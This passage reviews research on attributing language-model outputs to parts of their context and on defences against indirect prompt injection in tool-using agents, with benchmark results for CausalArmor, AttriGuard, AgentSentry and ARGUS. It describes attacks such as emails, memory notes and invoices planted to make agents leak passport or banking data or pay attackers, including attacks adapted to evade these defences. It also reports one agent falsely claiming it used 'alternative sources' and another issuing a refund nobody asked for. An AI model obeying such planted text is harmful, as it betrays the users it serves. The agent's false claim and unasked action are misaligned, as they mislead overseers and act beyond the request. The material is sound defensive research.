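Sampling random subsets of the passages addresses redundancy. Attention weights add up to 1, so more weight on one passage leaves less for others that support the same output. If $m$ tokens have the same attention score, each gets at most $1/m$ of the weight. Five copies of an instruction therefore share the attention, much as they share a Shapley value. A random 40% of the passages usually contains only one to three of the five copies, so each of those gets a larger share.

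Wang and colleagues ran AttnTrace on the same planted texts as TracLLM. It was more accurate than ContextCite on all six datasets and at least as accurate as TracLLM. On the three collections of long documents, its precision was 0.96 to 0.99, compared with 0.94 to 0.98 for TracLLM and 0.72 to 0.90 for ContextCite. It took 19 to 44 seconds per answer, while the other two took about six to eleven minutes. With false documents, its precision was 0.89 to 0.96, compared with 0.78 to 0.89 for TracLLM and 0.74 to 0.83 for ContextCite.

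AttnTrace also worked when several passages jointly caused the output. On the two-text attacks, it found 98% of the planted passages for the pair of instructions and 99% for the pair of false documents. A harder test split an instruction into four parts and scattered them across a document. One part introduced the task, two contained halves of the instruction, and the last told the model to join the halves and follow the result. AttnTrace found 77% to 87% of the planted passages when it could name five, and 88% to 98% when it could name ten. A competing method that scores each text independently found only 28% to 37% with five, although it had matched AttnTrace on ordinary planted instructions. For this test, AttnTrace computed its scores without the user's own instruction.

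Attention weights do not measure a joint effect, though. A random 40% of the passages contains all four parts only about 2% of the time, so for roughly half of the documents, none of the 30 samples would contain them all. AttnTrace still finds the parts because it gives the model the finished response along with each sample and records the attention from the response to each passage. It does not check whether the model would have produced that response from the sample. A passage could receive high attention because it resembles the response, even if removing the passage would not change the response.

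Deleting the passages that AttnTrace identifies is a better test of whether they caused the output. With three copies of an instruction in each MuSiQue document, the attack succeeded 77% of the time before the deletion and 1% afterwards. The deleted passages therefore usually contained enough of the planted text to stop the attack, but the test does not show which of them depended on each other.

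Attention weights are available only for open models. For closed models, Wang and colleagues fed the response to Llama-3.1-8B and used Llama's attention weights. This worked about as well for responses from GPT-5 as for Llama's own. In one example, they took a research paper of 18,350 words, hid an instruction in it to write a positive review, and had GPT-4o mini review the paper. AttnTrace took 36 seconds and ranked the segment with the instruction first. Memory may be a greater obstacle than time, since AttnTrace used about 40 gigabytes of GPU memory for a context of 30,000 tokens.

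Attention weights show where information came from, but not what it was. Sparse autoencoders can identify some of its content. These small networks learn to rewrite a model's internal state as a combination of a few features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Researchers can then graph how features in one part of a text affect features elsewhere. Ordinary sparse autoencoders produce separate features for every token, so the graph grows with the length of the text.

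Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, train the autoencoder on the average state over a whole turn of a conversation. For a conversation with 10 turns and 250 tokens, with 128 features in each of four layers, the graph has about 5,000 nodes instead of 128,000. The weight of the link from feature A to feature B is

$$W_{A\to B}=a_A\cdot\frac{1}{|T_A|}\sum_{t\in T_A}\hat d_A\cdot g_t,$$

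where $a_A$ is the strength of A in its turn $T_A$, $\hat d_A$ is the direction that represents A in the model's internal state, and $g_t$ is the gradient, which estimates how B would respond to a small change at token $t$.

A gradient can miss the same interactions as leave-one-out. If two features are both necessary, the output behaves like $x_Ax_B$, and its slope for each feature is 1 when both are present. If either suffices, the output behaves like $x_A+x_B-x_Ax_B$, and both slopes are 0 at that same point. The graph can therefore include two necessary turns as separate links without showing that they depend on each other, and it may omit two redundant turns.

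Der and colleagues checked the 40 strongest links in each graph by changing the source feature and measuring how the target feature responded. They used 300 conversations of two, four or six turns with a 7-billion-parameter model. The link weights correlated well with the measured responses, but less well in longer conversations. Der and colleagues suggest that interactions, which the gradient leaves out, accumulate as a conversation grows. If so, the approximation is least accurate for the long texts that the method is meant to handle.

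Another experiment used a system prompt with 12 paragraphs and eight questions, each related to one paragraph. The related paragraph always received a larger share of the attribution than it did for a neutral question, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. For a multiplication problem, the share attributed to the paragraph on showing mathematical steps rose from 6.2% to 7.0%. The experiment did not remove the paragraphs, so it is unclear how much each one affected the answer.

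The longest texts in the study were documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens. Der and colleagues used them to check whether the features matched the subject matter, and the two examples they present are encouraging. They did not trace an output back to parts of these documents, so the evidence for the title's "long-context attribution" comes mainly from the smaller graphs.

### Many elements and few interactions

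A method can handle 1,000 elements without finding any interactions among them. The table gives the approximate number of tokens each method would process for the 1,000-element prompt without caching. The figure for TracLLM covers only TracLLM's Shapley search.

| Method | Tokens read | Gives scores to combinations |
|---|---|---|
| AttnTrace, 30 samples | 1.2 million | No |
| ContextCite, 32 ablations | 1.6 million | No |
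| AttriBoT, keeping ten groups of ten | 11 million | No |
| TracLLM, $K=5$ | 23 million | No |
| Leave-one-out | 100 million | No |
| SPEX | 1.9 billion | Yes |
| ProxySPEX | 1 to 4 billion | Yes |

When two passages jointly cause an output, TracLLM and AttnTrace can return both, which is often all that someone investigating an attack needs. But their lists don't distinguish passages that are only effective together from passages that duplicate each other.

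As a compromise, an analyst can use one of the fast methods to choose about ten passages and then test every combination of them. With the other 990 elements in place, the 1,024 runs would process about 100 million tokens, a small fraction of what SPEX needs. If the analyst moved the ten passages to the end of the prompt, every run would begin with the same 99,000 tokens, and caching would reduce the total to about 600,000. But the model may respond differently to the reordered prompt, so the analyst should first check that the original output still has about the same probability.

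The fast method can still leave a cause off the list, so a larger $K$ is safer. A good test would be to plant the equivalent of the birthplace prompt in a long document, with one necessary text and two interchangeable ones. The experiments with TracLLM and AttnTrace used planted texts that were either duplicates or partners, so they don't show how often the methods would keep all three texts.

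## Experiments on prompt injection in agents

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as functions that read email, search files or send money. It adds each tool's result to its context before choosing the next step. Researchers who trace planted text in long documents look for the cause of an answer the model has already given, but a defence for an agent has to check an action before it takes effect.

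In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker's instructions reach the agent through a tool result instead of the user's request. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to summarise the day's unread emails and draft replies. One email contains an instruction to send the user's passport number to the attacker. The attacker has no access to the request or the model, but the email enters the same context as the request, and the model may follow the instruction.

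Some attacks require the agent to use a tool that the user's task does not, such as a payment tool during an email summary. Others use the right tool with the wrong inputs, as when the agent makes a payment the user asked for but sends it to someone else. These attacks are harder to stop because restricting which tools the agent may use does not help.

### Four runs for one action

A defence can't reject every action that depends on outside text, because useful actions often do. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) discusses the request "pay my latest electricity bill". The agent must read the bill to find the amount and the account, so the payment depends on the request and the bill together. By contrast, a planted instruction to do something unrelated may work almost equally well whatever the user asked for.

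Suppose an agent proposes an action, and an investigator measures the action's log-probability in four conditions, with the request and the document each present or missing. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Action | Both present | Request missing | Document missing | Both missing | Request's score | Document's score | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | −1 | −9 | −9 | −10 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
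| Hijacked | −1 | −1.5 | −10 | −10 | 0.5 | 9 | 0.5 |

The two scores are leave-one-out scores. For the legitimate action, removing either part lowers the log-probability from −1 to −9, so each part scores 8. The interaction is $-1-(-9)-(-9)+(-10)=7$, because either part alone raises the log-probability by only 1, from −10 to −9. For the hijacked action, the document supplies nearly all the support, scoring 9 while the request scores 0.5. The interaction is $-1-(-1.5)-(-10)+(-10)=0.5$.

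Single scores are enough to separate these two actions, since 9 is far more than 0.5. The interaction is more useful when the single scores tie. If the legitimate action had a log-probability of −17 with both parts missing, each part would still score 8, but the interaction would be 0, meaning that the request and the document each raise the action's probability independently.

Scores that tie near zero are also ambiguous. Suppose the user asks for a payment and a reminder in the inbox asks for the same one. The log-probability of the payment might be −1 with both, −1.2 with either one alone and −10 with neither. Each part scores only 0.2, but the interaction is −8.6, which shows that either part can replace the other. If the log-probability with neither were −1.4, each part would still score 0.2, but the interaction would be 0, and the agent would probably make the payment regardless of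 what the request and the reminder said.

A large interaction does not prove that an action is legitimate. If someone has altered the account number on the electricity bill, the payment still depends on both the request to pay the bill and the document that supplies the account number. Its four log-probabilities could be identical to those of a payment to the correct account.

### CausalArmor: comparing the request with each tool result

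CausalArmor (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, February 2026) relies on leave-one-out scores. It runs only when the agent has read untrusted text and proposes an action that the operator has marked as privileged, such as sending a message or writing a file. It treats each tool result as one span.

A smaller model, usually Gemma-3-12B, computes the log-probability of the proposed action $Y$ with the full context $C$, without the user's request $U$, and without each span $S$ in turn. The score of a part $X$ is

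$$\bar\Delta_X=\frac{\log P(Y\mid C)-\log P(Y\mid C\setminus X)}{|Y|},$$

where $|Y|$ is the length of the action in tokens. CausalArmor flags a span if

$$\bar\Delta_S>\bar\Delta_U-\tau.$$

With the default $\tau=0$, it flags any span that scores higher than the request, a pattern that Kim and colleagues call a dominance shift. With a higher $\tau$, it flags more spans.

When there is only one document, the full-context term cancels from this comparison, so the test is whether the action is more likely with the document alone than with the request alone. In the legitimate example, both log-probabilities are −9, so a small change can decide the outcome. If the log-probability with the request alone were −9.1, the document would score 8.1 and the request 8, and CausalArmor would flag the bill even though the interaction is 7.1.

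When CausalArmor flags a span, a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash in the experiments) rewrites it to remove instructions and keep the facts that the user's task needs. CausalArmor also replaces all the reasoning the agent wrote after the first flagged span with a placeholder. The agent then chooses its action again from the cleaned context, and CausalArmor executes that action without testing it a second time.

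Removing the agent's reasoning helps because the reasoning can redundantly repeat a planted instruction. In one test run, the user asked the agent to follow a landlord's notice about a rent increase, and the notice contained a planted instruction to make a payment. Cleaning removed the instruction from the notice, but the agent had already written a plan to make the payment and carried it out. When CausalArmor removed the plan too, the agent returned to updating the rent. Averaged over all models and attacks, removing the reasoning lowered attack success from 1.75% to 0.29%. The same redundancy may also make a planted instruction harder to detect, because the leave-one-out runs delete the tool result but keep any reasoning that repeats it.

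Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while reading planted instructions. The table gives results for the benchmark's standard attack.

| Agent's model | Benign tasks completed, undefended → defended | Attack success, undefended → defended | Time on benign tasks, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.6% → 56.3% | 32.5% → 0.6% | 1.30 |
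| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.4% → 82.5% | 2.3% → 0.0% | 1.27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.8% → 86.6% | 5.1% → 0.1% | 1.22 |

The success rate of two newer attacks stayed below 0.5% for all three models. PromptArmor, a defence that cleans every tool result without attribution, stopped about as many attacks, but with Gemini 3 Pro the agent completed only 77.3% of benign tasks and took 1.78 times as long as with no defence. Most of the security therefore seems to come from the cleaning, while the leave-one-out test saves time and preserves useful content.

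DoomArena is a harder test, in which the attacker is a language model that reads the conversation between a shopper and a retail agent and edits the product catalogue in response. On 115 tasks with Gemini 3 Pro, CausalArmor reduced the attack success rate from 88.87% to 3.65%. The agent completed 70.96% of benign tasks, down from 73.57% without the defence, and benign runs took 1.38 times as long. With PIGuard, a classifier trained to recognise injected text, the attack success rate was 5.57%, but the agent completed only 55.13% of benign tasks.

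Kim and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the probability that an attack succeeds at any of $T$ steps:

$$T\cdot M\cdot e^{-(\beta+\gamma)}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of malicious tools, $\beta$ is the log-probability gap by which the agent prefers the correct action without the injected span, and $\gamma$ is the further gap after cleaning. With ten steps, five malicious tools and $\beta + \gamma = 10$, the bound is about 0.2%. But the proof assumes that cleaning leaves a positive gap at every step, so it can't show that cleaning works. The bound also counts tools, although a single permitted tool can take many harmful arguments.

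Kim and colleagues acknowledge that each span's score is weaker when influence is spread over several spans. They found that attacks in AgentDojo usually had one decisive span. They leave tests of groups of spans, including Shapley-style methods, to future work.

### Lookups that resemble attacks

A score that measures dependence on outside text may penalise an agent for looking something up. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, tested this with 24 matched cases. In one case, the user asks the agent to send money to Alice, and either gives her account number or leaves the agent to get it from a banking tool. The account number, the transfer and the user's permission are the same in both versions.

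Code for this part of CausalArmor was not available, so Ahad and colleagues rebuilt its score from the published description, subtracting the untrusted text's influence from the request's. Moving the number to the tool result shifted the score toward indicating an attack in all 24 cases with both scoring models. At $\tau=0$, this changed the decision from allowing the transfer to flagging it in 20 cases with a Llama model and 18 with a Gemma model.

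The four conditions explain why. When the user gives the account number, the request alone makes the transfer likely, but when the number comes from the tool, the transfer needs both the request and the tool result. Removing the tool result then makes the transfer much less likely, so the tool's high leave-one-out score is correct, but it isn't evidence against the transfer.

When Ahad and colleagues changed the recipient from Alice to Mallory, whom the user had not authorised, the action's score was more suspicious on average than the legitimate lookup's. But the harmless change of source shifted the score further than the unauthorised change of recipient did, by 0.65 on average with Llama and 0.50 with Gemma. A threshold that flagged no legitimate actions caught only 12 of 48 unauthorised actions with Llama and 18 of 48 with Gemma.

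The same pattern appeared in benchmark tasks with no attack. Among 29 privileged decisions, the request had more influence than the tool results in 75% of cases where the user had given the needed value, but in only 17% of cases where the agent had to find it.

These results are a serious problem for any defence that blocks whatever the score flags. They matter less for CausalArmor, because it only cleans a flagged span, and cleaning done well leaves the account number in place. The loss of six to seven percentage points on benign tasks with the two stronger models is consistent with moderate harm.

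### AttriGuard: weakening commands and keeping facts

AttriGuard rewrites documents instead of deleting them, so that they inform the agent without directing it. At each step, it runs the agent a second time with the original request and the same past actions, but with every tool result rewritten. A language model turns structured data into prose and commands into neutral statements. For example, a command to send a report becomes a statement that the text recommends sending it. A stricter setting also weakens claims that an action is necessary.

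AttriGuard allows the original tool call if the second run produces the same one. If the second run calls the same tool with different arguments, a language model judges whether the original call still fits the user's request. Otherwise AttriGuard blocks the call and tells the agent to return to its task. If the past actions weren't kept fixed, the two runs could differ for harmless reasons, and AttriGuard would mistake the difference for an attack.

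The quantity that He and colleagues want to estimate is

$$\mathrm{CE}(c)=\log p(c\mid H)-\log p(c\mid H^{(0)}),$$

where $c$ is the tool call, $H$ is the full history and $H^{(0)}$ is an ideal version whose tool results supply facts but have no power to steer the agent. This is a leave-one-out score for the commands in the tool results. Commercial models often don't provide the probabilities, so AttriGuard checks only whether the call reappears.

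The electricity bill payment should pass this test even though it depends on both the request and the bill, because the rewritten bill still contains the amount and the account. AttriGuard rewrites all tool results at once, which makes it a form of joint ablation. It can therefore detect the combined influence of several spans, but it does not identify which ones were responsible. It also leaves the agent's earlier reasoning in place, and that reasoning can carry an injected plan forward, as in the landlord's notice example.

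In AgentDojo, AttriGuard reduced the average attack success rate from 16.9% to 0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 15.5% to 0% with Llama 3.3 70B. The share of benign tasks completed rose from 57.6% to 67.4% with Gemini and fell from 59.8% to 54.4% with Llama. Runs took about three times as long with AttriGuard. He et al. first removed 62 of the 944 attack cases because they involved no tools or because the user had let a document decide what the agent should do, as in a request to complete every item on a to-do list. The 0% results therefore don't cover tasks in which the user lets outside text direct the agent.

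Other experiments, with GPT-4.1-mini, support separating testing from acting. When AttriGuard only flattened structured data, 12.2% of attacks succeeded. When the agent worked directly from the rewritten text, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed 61.8% of benign tasks, down from 70.6%, probably because rewriting loses details the agent needs.

He and colleagues also gave an automated attacker full knowledge of the defence and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. It succeeded against AttriGuard in 6.6% of cases with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama, compared with 25% to 82% against the other defences. Every successful attack on AttriGuard had the same goal of getting the agent to visit a particular website, which the agent could mistake for a reasonable step in the user's task.

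Ahad and colleagues got a less favourable result for AttriGuard on their matched cases. It blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, but the difference is too uncertain to show which it blocks more often. The language-model judge blocked 85% of the unauthorised calls that reached it and 66% of the authorised ones. But more than half of the unauthorised calls never reached the judge, because the second run had produced exactly the same call.

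In full runs on 14 benchmark tasks where outside text conflicted with the user's request, AttriGuard reduced the rate of unauthorised outcomes from 24.3% to 2.9%. AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised proposals, and after 12 of them the agent went on to do what the user wanted. But all nine runs in which AttriGuard blocked an authorised proposal ended without the authorised result. The effect of a block thus depends on what the agent does next, which a test of single calls can't measure.

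### AgentSentry: four replays at each tool result

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the four-condition example. After each tool result, it replays the agent's next step with either the original request or a fixed question, and with either the raw tool result or a cleaned one. None of the replayed actions take effect. The fixed question is whether the tool result contains text that tries to control the agent, and the model has to quote any such text. The cleaned result is the raw one with the quoted text removed.

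AgentSentry compares whole tool calls, including all their arguments. Its main rule applies when, after the tool result is cleaned, the agent no longer proposes the same action for the original request and the model no longer names the same action in answer to the fixed question. Two further rules cover a gradual shift over the last three tool results and an action that matches an instruction detected earlier. If any rule applies, the agent chooses again from the cleaned context, and AgentSentry allows only actions that the request or the remaining evidence supports.

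The four replays also contain everything needed to compute an interaction. Let $p$ be the share of replays that produce the proposed action, which is 0 or 1 when there is one replay per condition. Two of the scores that Zhang and colleagues define are

$$S^U=p(\text{request, raw})-p(\text{question, raw}),$$
$$S^R=p(\text{request, cleaned})-p(\text{question, cleaned}).$$

The difference $S^U-S^R$ gives the interaction between the request and the removed instructions. Zhang and colleagues never calculate it. They use $S^U$ only to detect the gradual shift and $S^R$ only to inspect runs afterwards.

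One example has enough detail to compute the interactions. The user asks the agent to schedule a lunch, and a calendar entry contains a planted instruction to read and forward the user's email. The agent's first two proposals, looking up a contact and creating the event, appear whenever the original request is present, with or without the planted text, so the interaction for each is $1-0-1+0=0$. The third proposal, reading the unread email, appears only when both the original request and the raw tool result are present, so its interaction is $1-0-0+0=1$.

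This is the reverse of the invented example, where the legitimate action had the large interaction. One reason is that the cleaning removes only instructions, which the legitimate actions don't need, while the invented example removes the whole document. Another is that the fixed question gives the model a different task, so the proposed action is unlikely to reappear even if the planted text would cause it without any request. A defence based on interactions would therefore need separate thresholds for each way of removing text.

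Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSentry on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max. None of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded, whereas an average of 26% to 39% succeeded without a defence. Given the sample size, the true success rate for each model could still be as high as 0.39%. AgentSentry wrongly intervened in two to five of the 97 benign tasks, and benign runs with Qwen3-Max took 2.2 times as long.

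AgentSentry did less well when the harm took longer to develop. On 96 longer tasks, 11 attacks succeeded against it, compared with 37 against CausalArmor and 71 against AttriGuard. Half of these tasks involved attacks meant to make the agent collect more information than the user had asked for. Removing AgentSentry's rule for detecting gradual shifts raised the number of these attacks that succeeded from 7 to 43 out of 48, so scoring single steps can miss a cause that builds up over several.

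The study also provides a second set of results on AgentDojo for the two earlier defences.

| Defence | Attack success in its own paper | Average attack success in the AgentSentry study | Benign tasks with a wrong intervention in the AgentSentry study |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalArmor | 0% to 0.6% | 12.0% to 13.0% | 45% to 66% |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 1.5% to 7.3% | 21% to 26% |

The higher attack rates do not clearly refute the original results, because the studies used different models, attacks and versions of AgentDojo, and researchers have less reason to tune a rival's defence than their own. The evidence that CausalArmor often intervenes on benign tasks is stronger, because Ahad and colleagues found the same tendency with a separate reconstruction and a different kind of test.

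### ARGUS: checking whether the evidence supports the action

ARGUS keeps a graph of which inputs led to which actions, without removing anything or rerunning the agent. It also assigns a label, benign or anomalous, to each piece of text the agent reads. Text counts as anomalous if it conflicts with the task or contains a claim that nothing earlier in the run supports. When the agent proposes an action that would change something, a language model traces each of the action's arguments, such as an amount or an account number, back to the text it came from.

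If any argument depends on anomalous text, ARGUS checks whether the benign text alone would support the same action. The action must also stay within limits that ARGUS derived from the user's request at the start. In the electricity example, the agent may pay the amount printed on the bill, but no benign text supports an additional "service charge" mentioned only in a planted note. ARGUS then blocks the payment and returns a hint about what the agent should verify.

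The check on benign text looks for a sufficient set made up only of trustworthy evidence. But a language model judges whether the evidence is sufficient, without the agent being run on that evidence alone. Although Weng and colleagues describe ARGUS as causal, this check tests whether the evidence supports an action, not whether the evidence caused the action. Support may be more useful for security, because the user cares whether a payment is justified, regardless of which passage prompted it.

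Weng and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentLure, in which the user's request never contains all the details and the planted text fits the task. It combines 40 tasks with eight types of attack, for 320 attack cases. With GPT-4o-mini, the ARGUS defence reduced attack success from 28.8% to 3.8% and used 1.24 times as many tokens. When there was no attack, the agent completed 87.5% of the tasks with ARGUS and 92.5% without a defence, a difference of two tasks.

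MELON, an earlier defence, had the lowest attack rate on AgentLure, at 1.6%. It reruns the agent with the user's request masked and checks whether the agent makes the same tool calls, which resembles using only the "request missing" condition. However, MELON completed only 65% of the tasks without an attack. Under attack, it completed 10.9%, compared with 34.1% for ARGUS.

Every part of ARGUS contributed to the result. Attack success rose to 25.0% when ARGUS treated all text as benign, and to 11.2% without the check on whether benign evidence is sufficient. When the benchmark's developers rewrote the attacks with full knowledge of ARGUS, success rose to 5.9%. In one remaining failure, a forged invoice was the only source for the account number. The evidence was consistent but false, and detecting the forgery would have required a signature or an independent record.

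### Interaction scores have not been tried as a defence

None of these studies tests a defence that uses interaction scores. The table shows how much of the four-condition design each one covers.

| Defence | What it removes or changes | Conditions it compares |
|---|---|---|
| CausalArmor | The request, or one tool result | Both present, request missing, document missing |
| AttriGuard | The commands in all tool results | Both present, commands weakened |
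| AgentSentry | The request, the instructions in a tool result, or both | All four, but without computing the interaction |
| ARGUS | Nothing | None |

Adding interactions to CausalArmor would take little computation. With five tool results, it already does seven runs for each privileged action. Five more runs, each leaving out the request and one tool result, would give the interaction between the request and each result. Another ten would cover all pairs of tool results, for a total of 22, while testing every combination would take 64. CausalArmor can process its runs as one batch, so the extra runs would add less delay than their number suggests. One more run without any of the tool results would measure their combined influence, even if no single result has a high score.

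The 24 matched cases from Ahad and colleagues would be a good first test because they include the same authorised action with and without a lookup. If the invented example is realistic, a high interaction should lead CausalArmor to flag fewer legitimate lookups, and most attacks that ignore the user's request should still be detectable because their interaction is low.

It probably would not help stop the transfer to Mallory. That transfer also needs both the user's request to send money and the tool result that supplies the account, so the interaction could be as high as for the transfer to Alice. To stop it, the defence would have to check the recipient against what the user asked for, as ARGUS does using limits it draws from the request.

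## Attribution on recorded agent runs

People usually investigate an agent's behaviour after the agent has acted. They work from a trajectory, the recorded sequence of the agent's inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results, and try to find what in it led to a particular action. They have more time than a prompt-injection defence does, and the action need not be an attack or a failure. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that issues a refund when the customer only asked about a late parcel, because its memory records high scores for past refunds.

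A trajectory differs from an ordinary prompt because the agent wrote part of it. A stored memory can affect the last action directly, and it can also make the agent take an earlier step whose result affects that action.

### A memory that leads to a disclosure

Suppose a user asks an assistant how much the family spent last month. The assistant's memory contains a note to read a certain file before answering questions about money. The file contains account details and an instruction to email them to an outside address. The assistant opens the file and sends the email. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar run, in which an instruction in memory led the agent, through several tool operations, to disclose banking records.

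An investigator can remove the note in two ways. One is to delete it from the fixed record, keep everything after it, and compute the probability of the recorded email. The other is to rerun the agent without the note and see what it does. The table gives invented probabilities of the disclosure, based on the agent opening the file in 95% of reruns with the note and 2% of reruns without it.

| Note | File's text | Fixed record | Rerun |
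|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Missing | Present | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| Present | Missing | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Missing | Missing | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Deleting the note from the fixed record lowers the probability by only 0.05, because the file's text is still there. In the rerun, deleting the note lowers the probability by 0.83, because the agent rarely opens the file without it. The interaction between the note and the file is only $0.90-0.85-0.05+0.01=0.01$ in the fixed record, where both are already in the transcript. In the rerun it is $0.86-0.03-0.05+0.01=0.79$, a strong synergy, because the agent needs the note to find the file.

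Both results are correct. Holding the record fixed measures the note's direct effect on the last step, while rerunning the agent measures its total effect, which includes the path through the agent's tool call. The agent can continue safely from this transcript only if the file's text is removed, but removing either the note or the file is enough to prevent a repeat in new conversations.

Attribution is harder still when the agent's actions change the outside world. If the agent deleted a customer's record, a transcript edited to remove the deletion no longer matches the database. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that measuring the total effect then requires restarting the run from before the deletion, or changing the transcript and the database together.

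### From steps to sentences

Qian and colleagues work on the fixed record in two stages. They first divide the trajectory into components, each of which is one observation or one action by the agent. They then reveal the components in order and record how much each one raises the log-probability of the final action $a$:

$$g_i=\log p(a\mid C_1,\dots,C_i)-\log p(a\mid C_1,\dots,C_{i-1}).$$

This score is a component's contribution in chronological order, whereas a Shapley value averages over all orders. If two components are both necessary, the later one gets the credit, and if either is enough alone, the earlier one does. In the disclosure example, the note scores 1.6 and the file 2.9, while leave-one-out gives the note only 0.06. The method needs only one run per component, and every prompt it tests is an actual beginning of the trajectory, with nothing removed from the middle.

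The second stage scores the sentences inside the highest-scoring components. It adds two quantities, the drop in log-probability when sentence $s$ is missing and the log-probability with $s$ alone minus that with the full text $C$. The full-text terms cancel, which leaves

$$\phi(s)=\log p(a\mid s)-\log p(a\mid C\setminus s).$$

If a value function of 0 or 1 replaces the log-probability, and only two of a text's three sentences matter, those two each score 0 and the irrelevant one scores −1. The scores are the same whether both sentences are necessary or either suffices, so they do not distinguish synergy from redundancy. They do rank duplicates above irrelevant text, which leave-one-out cannot do.

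Qian and colleagues applied the method to eight runs by Llama-3.1-70B. In one, an email contained a planted instruction to send out the user's address. The method ranked that email first among the components and the instruction first among the email's sentences. In another run, the agent failed to find a report online, wrote a training manual anyway and claimed to have used "alternative sources". The highest-scoring component was the user's request, which described the report's findings, and this showed that the agent's claim was false.

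Two harmless cases show the effect of working on a fixed record. A delivery agent moved a parcel to the garage after the user reported heavy rain, and a fitness agent recommended gentle exercises after the user reported a knee injury. In both, the top component was a later step in which the agent restated the user's report, as a memory entry or a new training plan, rather than the report itself. The agent would presumably not have written the entry or the plan without the report.

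To measure accuracy, five people marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and Qian and colleagues kept those that all five had marked. The method's top-ranked sentence was one of these 94% of the time, compared with 81% for leave-one-out and for ContextCite. These figures correspond to 15 and 13 successes out of 16, so the advantage is about two cases. The test covers only the second stage, so it does not measure how often the first stage finds the right component.

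### A benchmark of long trajectories

Chen and colleagues published a much larger test in August 2026. It has 1,351 trajectories from AgentDojo and from two settings of Agent3Sigma, a security benchmark with longer and more realistic runs. In 409 trajectories the agent did what the user wanted, in 532 it did something unsafe, and in 410 it refused to. The longest trajectory has 97 components.

A language model labelled each trajectory. A program then checked the labels for formal errors, such as a cause placed after its effect, and a language model checked their meaning and sent faulty ones back for repair. The paper also mentions human review but gives no agreement figures for the reviewers. Every trajectory has exactly one primary cause. Some unsafe actions also have an attack chain, the steps that spread the attacker's influence, or an execution chain, the steps that carried out the harm.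 Chen and colleagues decided against a plain list of causes because it would not separate the root cause from steps that only passed information along, and because they expected annotators to agree on it less often.

Their examples also include supporting evidence and distractors. In one run, an agent refused to run a poisoned skill (a skill is a packaged set of instructions for a task). The labelled cause of the refusal is the skill's malicious description, and the agent's later findings about the skill are supporting evidence. This supporting evidence is not scored, because only unsafe actions have chain labels. In another run, the agent ignored an instruction planted in a tool result. The labelled cause of its action is the user's request, and the planted instruction is a distractor. Distractors are good tests because they look suspicious but had no effect.

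The table shows how often two methods ranked the primary cause first. "In order" is the first stage of the method from Qian and colleagues. The last column, calculated from the benchmark's counts, shows how often a rule that always picks the component just before the action would be correct.

| Behaviour | In order | Leave-one-out | Previous component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the user's task | 62% | 37% | 29% |
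| Unsafe action | 34% | 54% | 36% |
| Safety refusal | 15% | 70% | 50% |
| All | 37% | 54% | 38% |

Overall, the in-order method does no better than the trivial rule. Leave-one-out does better, but only on nearby causes. It found 92% of the causes directly before the action, compared with 45% for the in-order method, and 30% of those further back, compared with 32%. The decline is probably partly because long runs contain more wrong answers to choose from. Mediated influence would also make distant causes harder to find, because deleting an early step changes little once later steps contain what it contributed.

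The chain labels support the same conclusion. Leave-one-out recovered 64% to 90% of the execution chains among its top three components, but only 21% to 29% of the attack chains, which lie further upstream.

### Asking about one aspect of an action

Different parts of an action can have different sources. When an airline agent cancels a booking, a policy and the customer's consent explain why it cancelled, but the booking number comes from the customer's first message. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, September 2026) includes a question about the action in the attribution task. Its benchmark, A³Bench, has 1,396 questions of four kinds: which policy governed an action, where a value in it came from, how an earlier failure led to it, and what led to an unsafe action.

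The method runs on models of 2 to 3 billion parameters and needs no access to the agent's model. A small model chooses between the recorded action and an alternative that lacks the aspect being asked about, such as proceeding without that booking number. The gradient shows how sensitive this choice is to each earlier token, and the method gives more weight to tokens that resemble the words of the question. If three small models rank the same source first, the method returns it. Otherwise, a 4-billion-parameter model picks from their top candidates.

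Large models can also answer such questions directly by reading the whole transcript. On 1,041 test questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the right source 60.4% of the time, GPT-4.1 57.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 55.6% and Claude Haiku 4.5 40.5%. The small models together reached 64.5%. Stronger models have since replaced all four large ones, so these figures are weak evidence of what the best current models can do. Accuracy also varied widely between kinds of question.

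| Question | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Small models together |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed the action? | 54.3% | 85.9% |
| Where did this value come from? | 67.7% | 36.5% |
| How did an earlier failure lead here? | 22.2% | 41.6% |
| What lay behind the unsafe action? | 98.8% | 94.8% |

In 73% of the cases where the small models missed the origin of a value, they picked a later mention of it. In one run, an agent looked up a customer's ZIP code in an old order, used it to update another order, and then used it again in the customer's profile. The labeled origin is the lookup, but the small models chose the first update. The agent may have copied the code from that update, and deleting either copy alone would probably have left the action unchanged. Liu and colleagues describe their traces as the visible basis of an action, not as causal claims about the model's computation.

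### What one correct source can reward

A benchmark that labels only one source as correct gives a method no extra credit for finding a joint cause. If the label for the disclosure is the note, a method that returns the note and the file as a pair scores no higher than one that returns only the note. A method that ranks the file first gets no credit, although removing the file would also have prevented the disclosure.

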